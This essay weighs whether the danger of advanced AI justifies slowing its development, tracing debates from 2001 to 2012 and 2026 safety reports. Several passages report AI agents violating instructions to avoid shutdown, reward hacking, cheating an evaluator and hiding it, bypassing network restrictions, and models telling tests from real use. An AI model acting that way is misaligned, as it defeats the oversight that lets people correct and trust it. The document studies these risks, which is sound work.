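# Whether the danger of advanced AI justifies slowing its development when no complete safety solution exists

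## The question and the two opposing arguments

The debate over slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is about how to act when a technology may be extremely dangerous and nobody has a reliable way to make it safe. Some people conclude that developers should hold back until safety improves. Others reply that every course of action is dangerous, including waiting. Writers on "friendly AI", meaning advanced AI designed to benefit people and to keep doing so as it improves itself, worked out most of the arguments between 2001 and 2012, when such systems looked much more remote than they do now.

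Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. No one knows how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. A very fast one (a "hard takeoff") would leave little time to correct mistakes.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for lesser disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's people but allow eventual recovery, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. People have made most technologies safer by studying accidents after they happened, but that method fails for existential catastrophes because they allow no recovery.

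An AI could act against its developers' intentions without any malice, because they do not write its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network until the network performs well on the examples it receives. The measure of performance is only a proxy for what the developers want. A system scored on whether its software passes tests may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. Both can earn the same score. A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it later, in situations the training never covered. Whatever its goal, a capable system can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and gaining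 resources, which gives it a reason to resist correction. People can often notice and fix these problems in weaker systems, but the worry is that they could do neither with a superintelligence.

### How safe AI is at present

A complete safety solution would be a method that justifies near-certainty that an advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. A partial safety measure lowers the chance of catastrophe without removing it. Every measure in use today is partial. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, monitor what they do and limit what they can access. Combining them lowers the risk further. If each of three safeguards misses one dangerous act in ten, and they fail independently, only one act in a thousand gets past all three. But they may not fail independently. An AI that understood all the safeguards might evade them with a single plan, in which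 case three would protect little better than one.

Bengio and colleagues, whose assessment drew on more than 100 experts, found these safeguards improving but still limited. It has become harder to get harmful output from a model, but users can sometimes still do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The assessment found that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but the evidence for that finding dates from before December 2025.

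By July 2026 the tone was more pessimistic. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. An agent is a system that can plan and use tools to pursue a goal on its own. The panel added that agents had already violated instructions, in some laboratory cases to avoid being shut down.

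The panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes a later case outside the laboratory. Between May and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

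People did stop the agents, so this was not the lasting loss of control that Bengio and colleagues had in mind. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. But the incident does show that unwanted goals, the ability to pursue them and an environment that permits it can occur together in a real system. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two possible explanations. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents can give them aims nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done.

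Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the emphasis on the graver reading, arguing that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and sidelined a tried remedy, corporate liability. This objection does little to show that AI is safe, since a company that fails to contain its agents is also running an unsafe process. It is more relevant to the choice of remedy. If bad management caused the breach, liability and supervision could help soon, and extra years of technical research might add little.

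One might hope to settle such questions through interpretability, the study of what goes on in a neural network as it produces an answer. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long tried to understand these mechanisms fully by breaking networks into parts that people can interpret. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a fear that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

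A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, had described a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems the team could work on directly. Two teams changing course does not prove that fully explaining how a model works is impossible, and Lindsey's case rests largely on how urgently safety work needs the tools now. Still, a full explanation would be one of the more natural foundations for a complete safety solution, and producing one is no longer either team's main goal.

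These assessments are less independent than they look, because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. But many other experts worked on both, and the interpretability teams belong to companies with a strong commercial reason to present their systems as safe. So the claim that safety is incomplete is about as well supported as any in this debate.

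### The forms of slowing

Slowing means any deliberate delay in reaching more capable AI, and people who favour it can have very different things in mind.

In the mildest form of slowdown, developers carry on but take longer over each step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on this under the name "pacing the frontier". Companies can hardly agree on a pace that outsiders cannot see, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

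A pause is a temporary stop to building or training more capable AI. A company can pause alone, as OpenAI did briefly in 2026, or many can pause together.

Under delayed release, a developer continues training but holds back the finished model. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Holding a model back limits misuse by the public and gives defenders time to prepare. It does not prevent harm that an AI causes before release, such as the damage the OpenAI agents did during training and evaluation.

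Under an international ban, states would forbid AI beyond some level of capability, either permanently or until developers met agreed conditions. Unlike a voluntary pause, a ban would bind developers who would rather continue, provided that governments could detect violations. Relinquishment goes further and means never developing the technology at all. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed it in 2000 for technologies he judged too dangerous to pursue, including intelligent robots.

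Delaying advanced AI and permanently relinquishing it need different justifications. If the reason for delay is that safety will improve with time, the delay should end once safety is good enough. Relinquishment makes sense only if safety will never be good enough, or if the benefits of advanced AI are not worth even a small risk.

### The arguments as premises

On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". The argument for slowing AI development starts from the size of the danger and the lack of a solution.

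1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and nobody could undo the result.
2. No existing method justifies near-certainty that this will not happen.
3. With more time, people would find ways to make it less likely.
4. Therefore developers should wait.

The argument against goes like this.

1. No course of action is free of risk, and that includes never building advanced AI.
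2. Waiting has its own dangers. People go on dying of diseases that AI might help to cure, a catastrophe of some other kind may strike, and a less careful developer may get there first.
3. A consideration that applies to every option is not, by itself, a reason to choose one of them over the others.
4. Therefore the fact that some risk remains in advanced AI is not, by itself, a reason to wait.

These conclusions do not quite contradict each other. The argument against slowing ends with a claim about what counts as a reason, and someone could accept it and still favour a long pause because the risk from AI is *large*, rather than merely above zero. The argument for slowing also has a gap, because its third premise covers only how time reduces the danger from AI and not what else happens in the meantime.

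The arguments above concern whether to wait before building advanced AI, but governments also face a choice about whether to wait before regulating it. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while conclusive evidence of harm may come too late to be useful. A demand for proof can therefore support either side, since people can ask for proof of safety before anyone builds or proof of danger before anyone slows down. Uncertainty alone does not determine who should have to provide that proof.

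### How total risk changes with delay

What both arguments leave out is how the total risk changes as the delay gets longer. A small calculation makes the gap visible. Suppose developers build advanced AI after a delay of *t* years. Let *p(t)* be the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, and let *h* be the chance, in each year of waiting, of an existential catastrophe from some other cause. To come through, humanity has to survive the years of waiting and then survive the arrival of AI, so the total risk is

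*R(t)* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *p(t)*).

One more year of delay lowers this total only if *p* falls during that year by more than roughly *h*.

The premises of both arguments can all be true whether or not waiting is the better choice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% if developers build it now, and other causes carry a risk of 0.2% a year. If a year of work lowers the risk from AI to 9%, the total risk after waiting is about 9.2%, so waiting is better. If the same year lowers it only to 9.9%, the total is about 10.1%, so waiting is slightly worse. In both cases, the loss would be irreversible, safety is incomplete, time helps, no option is free of risk and waiting is dangerous.

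The real comparison is harder than this. Deaths from disease during a delay are a grave loss but not an existential one, so they are not part of *R*, and weighing them against extinction requires a value judgment. Also, *p* does not necessarily fall with time. It could rise if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, or if computing power builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

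So anyone who argues for slowing AI development has to assume that the danger from AI would fall during the proposed delay by more than waiting would add to other dangers. To conclude "do not wait" from "remaining risk is no reason to wait", one has to assume that it would not. The following sections examine what determines which assumption is true, starting with a 2001 exchange that weighed the two dangers directly against each other.

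## Comparing the risks of waiting and proceeding: the dispute of 2001

In the spring of 2001, members of an internet mailing list argued over whether it was more dangerous to build advanced AI or to wait. They were partly responding to Bill Joy, whose *Wired* article a year earlier had made the case for never building it.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nanotechnology meant building things atom by atom, eventually with tiny self-copying machines called assemblers. Joy argued that self-copying makes these technologies dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons are not, because a single escaped organism or machine can become many. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies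 to require only knowledge, so that a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, after rejecting the alternatives. He thought that leaving Earth would abandon most of the people on it, and that the danger might follow those who left. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed using nanotechnology to build a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, and that defences against robots or engineered organisms would be at least as dangerous to develop as the things they defended against.

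Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries to agree. Such weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, so the country was safer not developing them. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly kept a large weapons programme.

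Joy accepted that the new technologies would be harder to give up. Companies were developing them for ordinary markets, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He thought verification would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. He also called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk. He therefore anticipated the main objection, but he never estimated the chance that relinquishment would work.

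Critics focused on that gap. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic.

### The exchange on the Extropians list

The mailing list belonged to the same movement as the Extropy Institute, which More had helped to found. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) described the Extropians as futurists, centred in California, who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Eugene Leitl, a regular contributor to the list, nonetheless wanted AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". He compared building AI to letting one's children play Russian roulette, and he thought a non-negligible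 chance of disaster was enough reason to oppose it. He agreed with Joy about the danger but had no interest in relinquishment as a doctrine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that intended to build friendly AI itself and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He replied on 30 April, in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that no amount of effort can eliminate existential risk entirely, so the task is to minimise it.

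This reply to Leitl's stated rule is correct. Waiting also carries a non-negligible chance of catastrophe, so the rule forbids waiting too. But the reply doesn't show which option has the lower risk.

Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer on the list, asked Leitl what it would mean to be ready and how anyone would know. Leitl (2001), in a message under the same title, answered that it meant to "reduce the vulnerability" of people. He had in mind people gradually turning themselves into uploads, computer programs that reproduce individual brains. They would then be much like the AIs they feared, and the threat of extinction would recede. He admitted that the plan was shaky, since the first uploads might lose patience with everybody else. In *Re: Revolting AI*, Leitl (2002) opposed building a self-improving AI during a "window of high vulnerability", while large numbers of slow biological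 people still depended on the Earth's ecosystem. He had nothing against AI as such, which he considered inevitable in the long run.

This answers Broderick but sets a very demanding condition. On this account, readiness depends on transforming humanity and has little to do with making AI safe. Nobody could say whether the transformation would take decades or centuries.

Leitl's account of the danger also counts against his advice. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than human-written software, so more and more computing power was going to waste. He expected that someone would eventually breed programs by mutation and selection, and that the result might escape into the network and use the idle capacity all at once. People now call this kind of build-up an overhang. Leitl also thought uploading was much harder than AI. If he was right about both, each year spent waiting for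 uploads leaves more idle hardware for the AI that arrives first.

Anders Sandberg (2001), then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, replied in the same thread that Leitl had assumed a sudden jump in software quality without giving a reason for it. He argued that programmers neglected efficiency because new hardware was cheaper than better code. If hardware progress slowed for a while, they would have a strong economic incentive to improve their code, and they might do so gradually.

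Leitl defended the jump by extrapolating from four or five decades in which software had lagged behind. He added that a program that evolves its own method of mutation becomes better at improving itself, so each improvement could speed up the next. He thought the world might avoid the explosion if some unfashionable method began to give impressive results early, because everyone would rush to adopt it and the idle capacity would never build up.

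Sandberg had worked on evolving such mutation methods and found it very hard. Artificial evolution did well on small, specialised modules and badly on large, ill-defined problems. He had also seen no evidence that computing power alone would produce smarter behaviour. Leitl joked that it was no fun to have his "half-baked arguments" spotted so quickly, and conceded that getting the process started might take several decades of hard work.

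Neither Sandberg nor Leitl forecast what followed especially well. More computing power has made AI far more capable, which Sandberg doubted it would do by itself. Leitl feared a single leap, but the improvement has come through a long series of systems. He thought early adoption would prevent a leap, and the field's rush into large neural networks looks rather like that. A leap could still come later. The disagreement matters for the timing of any delay. If AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and stop when they see trouble, so there is less need to stop early. If it jumps, they would have to stop before anyone has seen a dangerous system to be safe.

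Others in the thread disagreed about whether people needed to prepare. Samantha Atkins believed that valuing other minds comes from intelligence, so a very intelligent AI would be benevolent without anyone's help. Marlow (2001), also in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, observed that people tend to value creatures less the further below them in intelligence they are, from monkeys down to bacteria, and wondered where an AI would draw the line. Analogies with human beings cannot settle whether intelligence would make an AI benevolent. Yudkowsky thought an AI could be benevolent only if somebody designed it that way, which is why he cared so much about who built it.

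### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Yudkowsky thought that calls for relinquishment came from an emotional inability to accept any existential risk, and he used invented figures to show where that leads. Suppose an attempt to stop AI has a 1% chance of removing the risk altogether. In the other 99% of cases the attempt fails, rogue groups build the technology in secret, and the risk is 60%. Going ahead openly carries a risk of 20%. The total risk from trying to stop is then

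0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4%,

almost three times the risk of going ahead. But a person who regards a 60% risk and a 20% risk as equally intolerable will still try to stop, because no other choice offers any hope of zero. In June 2001 Yudkowsky repeated the argument in a near-book-length design proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), this time with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. That comes to 85.5%, again against 20%.

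The calculation is right, so what matters is where the inputs come from. Let *q* be the chance that the attempt to stop succeeds, *f* the risk if it fails, and *r* the risk of going ahead. If success removes the risk entirely, trying to stop is better whenever

(1 − *q*) × *f* < *r*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *r*/*f*.

If the risk is 20% when development proceeds and 60% after a failed attempt to stop it, as in Yudkowsky's example, stopping is safer if its chance of success is above two thirds. If that chance is only 1%, stopping is still safer if the risk after failure is below about 20.2%, because a failed attempt that leaves the world almost as it was adds almost no risk, and even a small chance of success then makes it worthwhile. The argument against stopping therefore depends on two forecasts, that a ban would almost certainly fail and that its failure would triple the danger. Yudkowsky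 gave reasons for thinking both likely, but the numbers are only illustrations.

The figures favor Joy in one respect, since a world that successfully gave up AI would still face pandemics and nuclear war, so its risk would not be zero. The psychological diagnosis, that Joy could not tell 20% from 60%, is less fair to him. Joy did compare alternatives, and he rejected shields because he thought building them would add as much danger as it removed. He seems instead to have disagreed with Yudkowsky about the probabilities.

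It is also odd that the calculation came in reply to Leitl, who had waved relinquishment aside. A moderate slowdown is not among its options. Such a slowdown would aim to reduce the risk, with no pretence of removing it, and its failure might do much less damage than a failed worldwide ban. If *s* is the risk when the slowdown works, the condition becomes

*q* > (*f* − *r*) / (*f* − *s*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a slowdown lowers the risk from 20% to 12% if it works and raises it to 24% if it backfires. It then needs only a better than one-in-three chance of working to reduce the overall risk. Both the promised benefit and the penalty for failure are much smaller than in Joy's proposal.

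Yudkowsky (2001) did discuss something like this a month later. *Re: making microsingularities* asked whether "a deliberate Slow Singularity" would help, where the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He granted that programmers would have longer to work with a near-human AI, which might be nice but should not be necessary if they had designed it well. But he argued that the news would leak and cause a panic, and that a hostile AI would refuse to slow down anyway. Even if all the friendly AIs agreed to wait, somebody would eventually create an unfriendly one that did not. He also thought politicians would postpone the decision forever once they were able to.

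Most of this concerns slowing an AI that already exists, whereas Leitl wanted people to wait before building one. The worry that the AI might refuse to slow down therefore doesn't apply to his proposal, though the worries about rivals and procrastination do. Yudkowsky also accepted slowing down as a necessary risk if the project is "seriously unprepared". He seems to have considered this case unusual, but judging by the expert assessments of 2026, it may describe every leading developer.

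*Creating Friendly AI* includes a safeguard that Yudkowsky called controlled ascent. An AI that had made 50,000 improvements to itself without human review would stop improving and call its programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. If that failed, an emergency shutdown would follow at 51,050. So Yudkowsky had no objection in principle to a delay for safety, but he wrote that the time spent on controlled ascent must be short compared with the project's lead over its competitors.

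### The argument for building friendly AI first

Yudkowsky's message to Leitl linked to the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, which compares the risks more fully. The chapter concludes that people should speed up the safest AI project they can find. Some steps in its argument are weaker than others.

Yudkowsky began with the order in which technologies arrive. He expected both AI and nanotechnology within the foreseeable future and considered both existential risks. He argued that AI should come first because a friendly AI could help with nanotechnology, for example by working on defences while refusing to design weapons, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He also believed that AI was intrinsically the safer of the two, but considered this irrelevant because the order should depend on how much success with one technology reduces the danger from the other.

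That comparison omits the AI safety work that people could do during a delay. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%, and suppose a friendly AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely. Building AI first gives a total risk of 20%, while building nanotechnology first gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, so AI should come first. But if people used the extra time to halve the risk from AI, building nanotechnology first would give a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and would be the better order. The argument for building AI first therefore works only if delay does little to make AI safer.

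The argument for hurrying also depended on a poor forecast. Joy thought the breakthrough leading to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and Leitl (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, would have been very surprised not to see primitive self-assembling molecular circuits in the same period. AI has advanced enormously since then, but nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, so nanotechnology no longer gives much reason to hurry. One can still make the argument about another danger, such as engineered pandemics.

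Yudkowsky argued that delay does not help because computing power keeps growing. The intelligence needed to create AI was far above human ability in 2001, but he expected it to fall as computers improved, until the most capable research team could succeed. He did not expect faster computers to reduce the understanding needed to make AI friendly. He reasoned that if AI arrived as soon as it was barely possible, its creators would be brilliant enough to have a good chance of making it safe. If it arrived later, less able people could build it too, and with enough computing power someone might even create it by accident.

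This argument is ingenious, but it moves from a claim about computing power to a claim about time. Faster computers may not make friendliness any easier, but ten more years of research might help a great deal. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky himself expected to improve his theory "with time and experience". The case for waiting depends on whether safety research progresses faster than the skill needed to build AI falls, which is an empirical question that can't be settled by the picture of the descending line.

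The skill of AI's creators also did not guarantee that they would understand their systems well. Yudkowsky assumed a team that designed its AI deliberately, and predicted that friendliness would take less than a tenth of the programming effort the rest of the system required, so a careful project would be barely slower than a careless one. He warned that this would no longer hold if computing power became so plentiful that "directed evolution", a search through many possible programs, worked as well as intelligent design. Safety would then become most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive such a competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. Modern training uses vast computing power to find systems whose workings their developers only partly understand. Although it is not evolution in his sense, it is closer to the case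 he feared than to the one on which he based his advice.

His objection to bans starts with Joy's use of the word "we". Humanity is not united enough to relinquish anything, he argued, and if it were, ending world hunger would be easier. Some countries might adopt a ban, but computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries outside the agreement, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He challenged anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing to start by ridding the world of nuclear weapons. He concluded that relinquishment makes sense only if delaying the technology by a few years is worth letting someone outside the agreement develop it first.

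If a ban restrained only careful builders, it would give careless ones the lead, but whether a ban would work that way is a prediction. The most advanced AI of 2026 has come from a small number of companies with huge computing facilities, which are easier to find than hackers in basements. Predicting what today's rivals would do during a slowdown also requires evidence that nobody had in 2001.

Yudkowsky had a similar view of regulation. He expected legislators to choose whatever rules sounded most plausible to them, probably something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. Such rules treat an AI as an enemy to restrain, and he thought no restraint would hold an AI that had stopped wanting to be friendly. Good rules would also be hard to enforce. Specialists in nanotechnology had proposed that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints, which an inspector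 can check, but no inspector can check in the same way whether programmers have been honest with themselves about their AI's goals. Yudkowsky compared requiring such honesty to requiring well-organised code by law, which could at most force bad programmers to make their code *look* well organised. He thought a review board would do some good if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, but he expected the harm from its interference with the other projects to outweigh this.

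The difficulty of verification remains a good point. But Yudkowsky also objected that no law could both be checkable in court and guarantee a friendly AI. This holds regulation to a standard he rejected for AI itself. If a 20% risk can be acceptable because the alternatives are worse, then a law that prevents only some disasters should also be compared with the alternatives.

Yudkowsky ultimately recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you want to come first and accelerating it. Unlike a ban, this does some good even if few people join in. His own institute was the obvious candidate for such support, which is a reason to look closely at his estimates, though it does not refute him. The institute's sense of urgency was also premature. Around November 2000, Brian Atkins told the list in *Re: Humor* that a competing AI project, due for completion by about 2003, had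 a "greater than zero" chance of "waking up". Nothing of the kind happened, but a mistaken belief that rivals are close can make people rush as much as a correct one.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, thought Yudkowsky had misjudged where the danger would come from. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that individual researchers might have the important ideas, but wealthy organisations would build the most powerful systems, using 5-billion-dollar computers rather than the 5,000-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Whatever the researchers wanted, a corporation would give its AI the goal of making profits, and a government would give its AI the goal of increasing political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests,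 through regulations and an agency to monitor AI development. Societies already restrained the makers of cars and household chemicals in this way.

The following day Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world and that the problem is people who would do it by accident. He argued that an organisation that tried to give an AI selfish goals would fail even at that, because it would not understand what it was building. People fighting over an AI's values were, in his view, fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

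This is a strong objection to rules meant as recipes for safe AI, but a weaker one to rules that tell people when not to proceed. If a project's researchers lack the understanding and no guideline can supply it, stopping the project is a rather natural response, and an agency could order that without knowing how to build a friendly AI. Yudkowsky also conceded that his own theory was incomplete and that it was "alarming" not to have a full specification. Two years earlier he had advised people to accelerate the safest project. By his own account, that project's researchers did not yet know how to make its AI safe.

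Yudkowsky attributed their disagreement to different pictures of AI. He read Hibbard as imagining tools that improve gradually in many hands, with values that developers can specify and officials can inspect. Yudkowsky himself expected a single system to improve itself very rapidly, the hard takeoff described earlier. He was not worried about programs that could not do this, and was prepared to leave them to "ordinary politics".

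Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, largely accepted this account of the dispute. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give the public time to notice and governments time to act. He opposed regulating the research of 2003, since nothing yet approached real intelligence, but favored regulation once it did, as the best of several bad alternatives. He considered prohibition technically impossible and politically unlikely, and he put the probability that unregulated development would produce an unsafe AI close to 1.

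He rejected the objection that regulation would give the lead to projects that ignored it, arguing that those projects would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, which would slow them down too. He expected large companies to comply, and thought a government could put its vast resources into a safe AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate. He called this a disturbing problem and hoped that democracies would multiply, cooperate better and develop advanced AI first.

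Hibbard was right about who would build advanced AI, since wealthy organisations own the most powerful systems and the machines they run on. Yudkowsky was right that things can go wrong even when the builders intend no harm, as happened in the 2026 incident at OpenAI. These claims are compatible, because commercial pressure can make an organisation careless, and carelessness causes accidents. Yudkowsky's hope that the most advanced projects would be best able to handle safety looks less plausible after that incident, since OpenAI is among the most advanced developers. It is harder to tell whether governments would have done better, or whether they will get the decades of warning that Hibbard expected.

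### The burden of proof

Leitl had asked whether it was too much to ask that developers wait. Yudkowsky ended his reply by saying that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing development reduces risk in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases risk.

This is a fair request to make in an argument, since Leitl had offered vivid comparisons but no account of what people would do with the extra time to make AI less dangerous. It is much less convincing as a rule for deciding what to do. Adding detail to a forecast does not add evidence for it, and each further step is another that could be wrong. Yudkowsky's forecast had more steps than Leitl's, and the part about nanotechnology did turn out to be wrong. Both sides also rely on a forecast of how the total risk changes with delay, so putting the whole burden of proof on one merely decides the matter in favour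 of the other.

Hibbard put the burden of proof on the builders, who would have to satisfy regulators that their designs were safe. There are good reasons for this when a project is about to create a new danger. Its developers know the most about the system, they expose everyone else to the risk, and an existential catastrophe is permanent, while people can usually end a mistaken delay. The last reason is weaker when a careless competitor is close behind, because a developer who waits may not get another chance to finish first.

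How much the advocates of slowing AI have to prove depends on what they propose. For a short delay by a developer with a comfortable lead, they may only need to name the safety work that the delay would allow. A worldwide ban needs much more support, including some reason to believe that it would hold and that its collapse would not leave things far worse. Yudkowsky's arithmetic depends on the chance that a ban would hold and the harm if it collapsed, and Joy gave no figures for either. Yudkowsky later reconsidered his own position, and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how in late 2002 he looked back with alarm at his early plans for AI.

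## Whether to demand proof of safety first: the debate from 2002 to 2012

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky had abandoned the case for speed that he had made to Leitl, and he came to believe that nobody should build AGI before knowing how to make it safe. Goertzel, who was trying to build one, replied that nobody could know this in advance and that the work should go on anyway. They disagreed about proof because they disagreed about how dangerous an AI would probably be if nobody had shown it to be safe.

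### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) treated delay as the main danger. He proposed building an AI that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferred 2005, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He told supporters to be ready to oppose any regulation of AI, and to evade it if they lost. He thought a bad enough law might force the project to move to Australia or China.

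By 2001 he had added that the AI must be friendly, but he was still in a hurry. By his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), the larger change came when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that carrying them out would have been fatal. It bothered him that his reasoning had looked careful. He had acknowledged that he might be fundamentally mistaken and had given reasons for accepting that risk, but he had known too little about how such systems behave to judge how large it was.

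He decided that the only safe policy for someone in that position is not to proceed until they know positively that the ground is safe. Even the best project in the field could kill everyone. He also suspected that AGI researchers imagined losing to a rival much more vividly than making a fatal mistake themselves.

On this view, the 2001 comparison of a 20% risk with a 60% risk is still valid, but Yudkowsky lost confidence that anyone could tell a 20% risk from a 95% one. If the careful project is nearly as dangerous as the careless one, there is little point in helping it win.

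Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on finishing the safety work first would probably not be first to build. He thought a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods was unlikely to affect the future at all. He also expected people who worked on safety without a concrete design to miss important things. He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would, and he advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since that was probably the one that would matter.

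Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. He thought safety was a very small target, so a design that was slightly off would miss it completely. Yudkowsky added that making an AI friendly means choosing a different kind of AI from the beginning, because developers can't attach doing the right thing to a finished AI as a module. He therefore thought a team that raced ahead on capability would not be partway to a friendly AI.

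Both positions fit into one comparison. Let *w* be the chance that the careful project finishes first, *a* the chance that its AI turns out safe, and *b* the chance that a rival's AI does. The chance of a good outcome is then

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* = *b* + *w*(*a* − *b*).

More safety research raises *a* to some higher value *a′*, but the time it takes lowers *w* to *w′*. The delay is worthwhile if

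*w′*(*a′* − *b*) > *w*(*a* − *b*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's AI would certainly be fatal and that the careful project has a 50% chance of finishing first if it hurries. If its hurried design has a 1% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5%. If years of research would raise that 1% to 50% but cut the chance of finishing first to 5%, the chance of a good outcome would be 2.5%. Waiting would then be five times better, even though the project would almost certainly lose the race. But if the hurried design had a 40% chance of being safe, hurrying would give a 20% chance of a good outcome, and Legg would be right.

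So the dispute depends on how safe an unproven design is likely to be. Nesov seems to have seen this, because he allowed an exception to the rule. He wrote that if disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain, people should use a design with a known 1% chance of success. His demand for safety is therefore a comparison of risks, with a very pessimistic estimate for designs that nobody understands.

### A rule for builders

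Yudkowsky's new rule covered only when a builder should hold back, and neither he nor his colleagues campaigned for governments to hold everybody back. In a draft chapter on AI and global risk, later published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI was that "people conclude too early that they understand it". But he remained doubtful about general slowdowns because he thought a small group could speed up a technology on its own but could not slow one down, which was also the reason behind his "selective support" of 2001.

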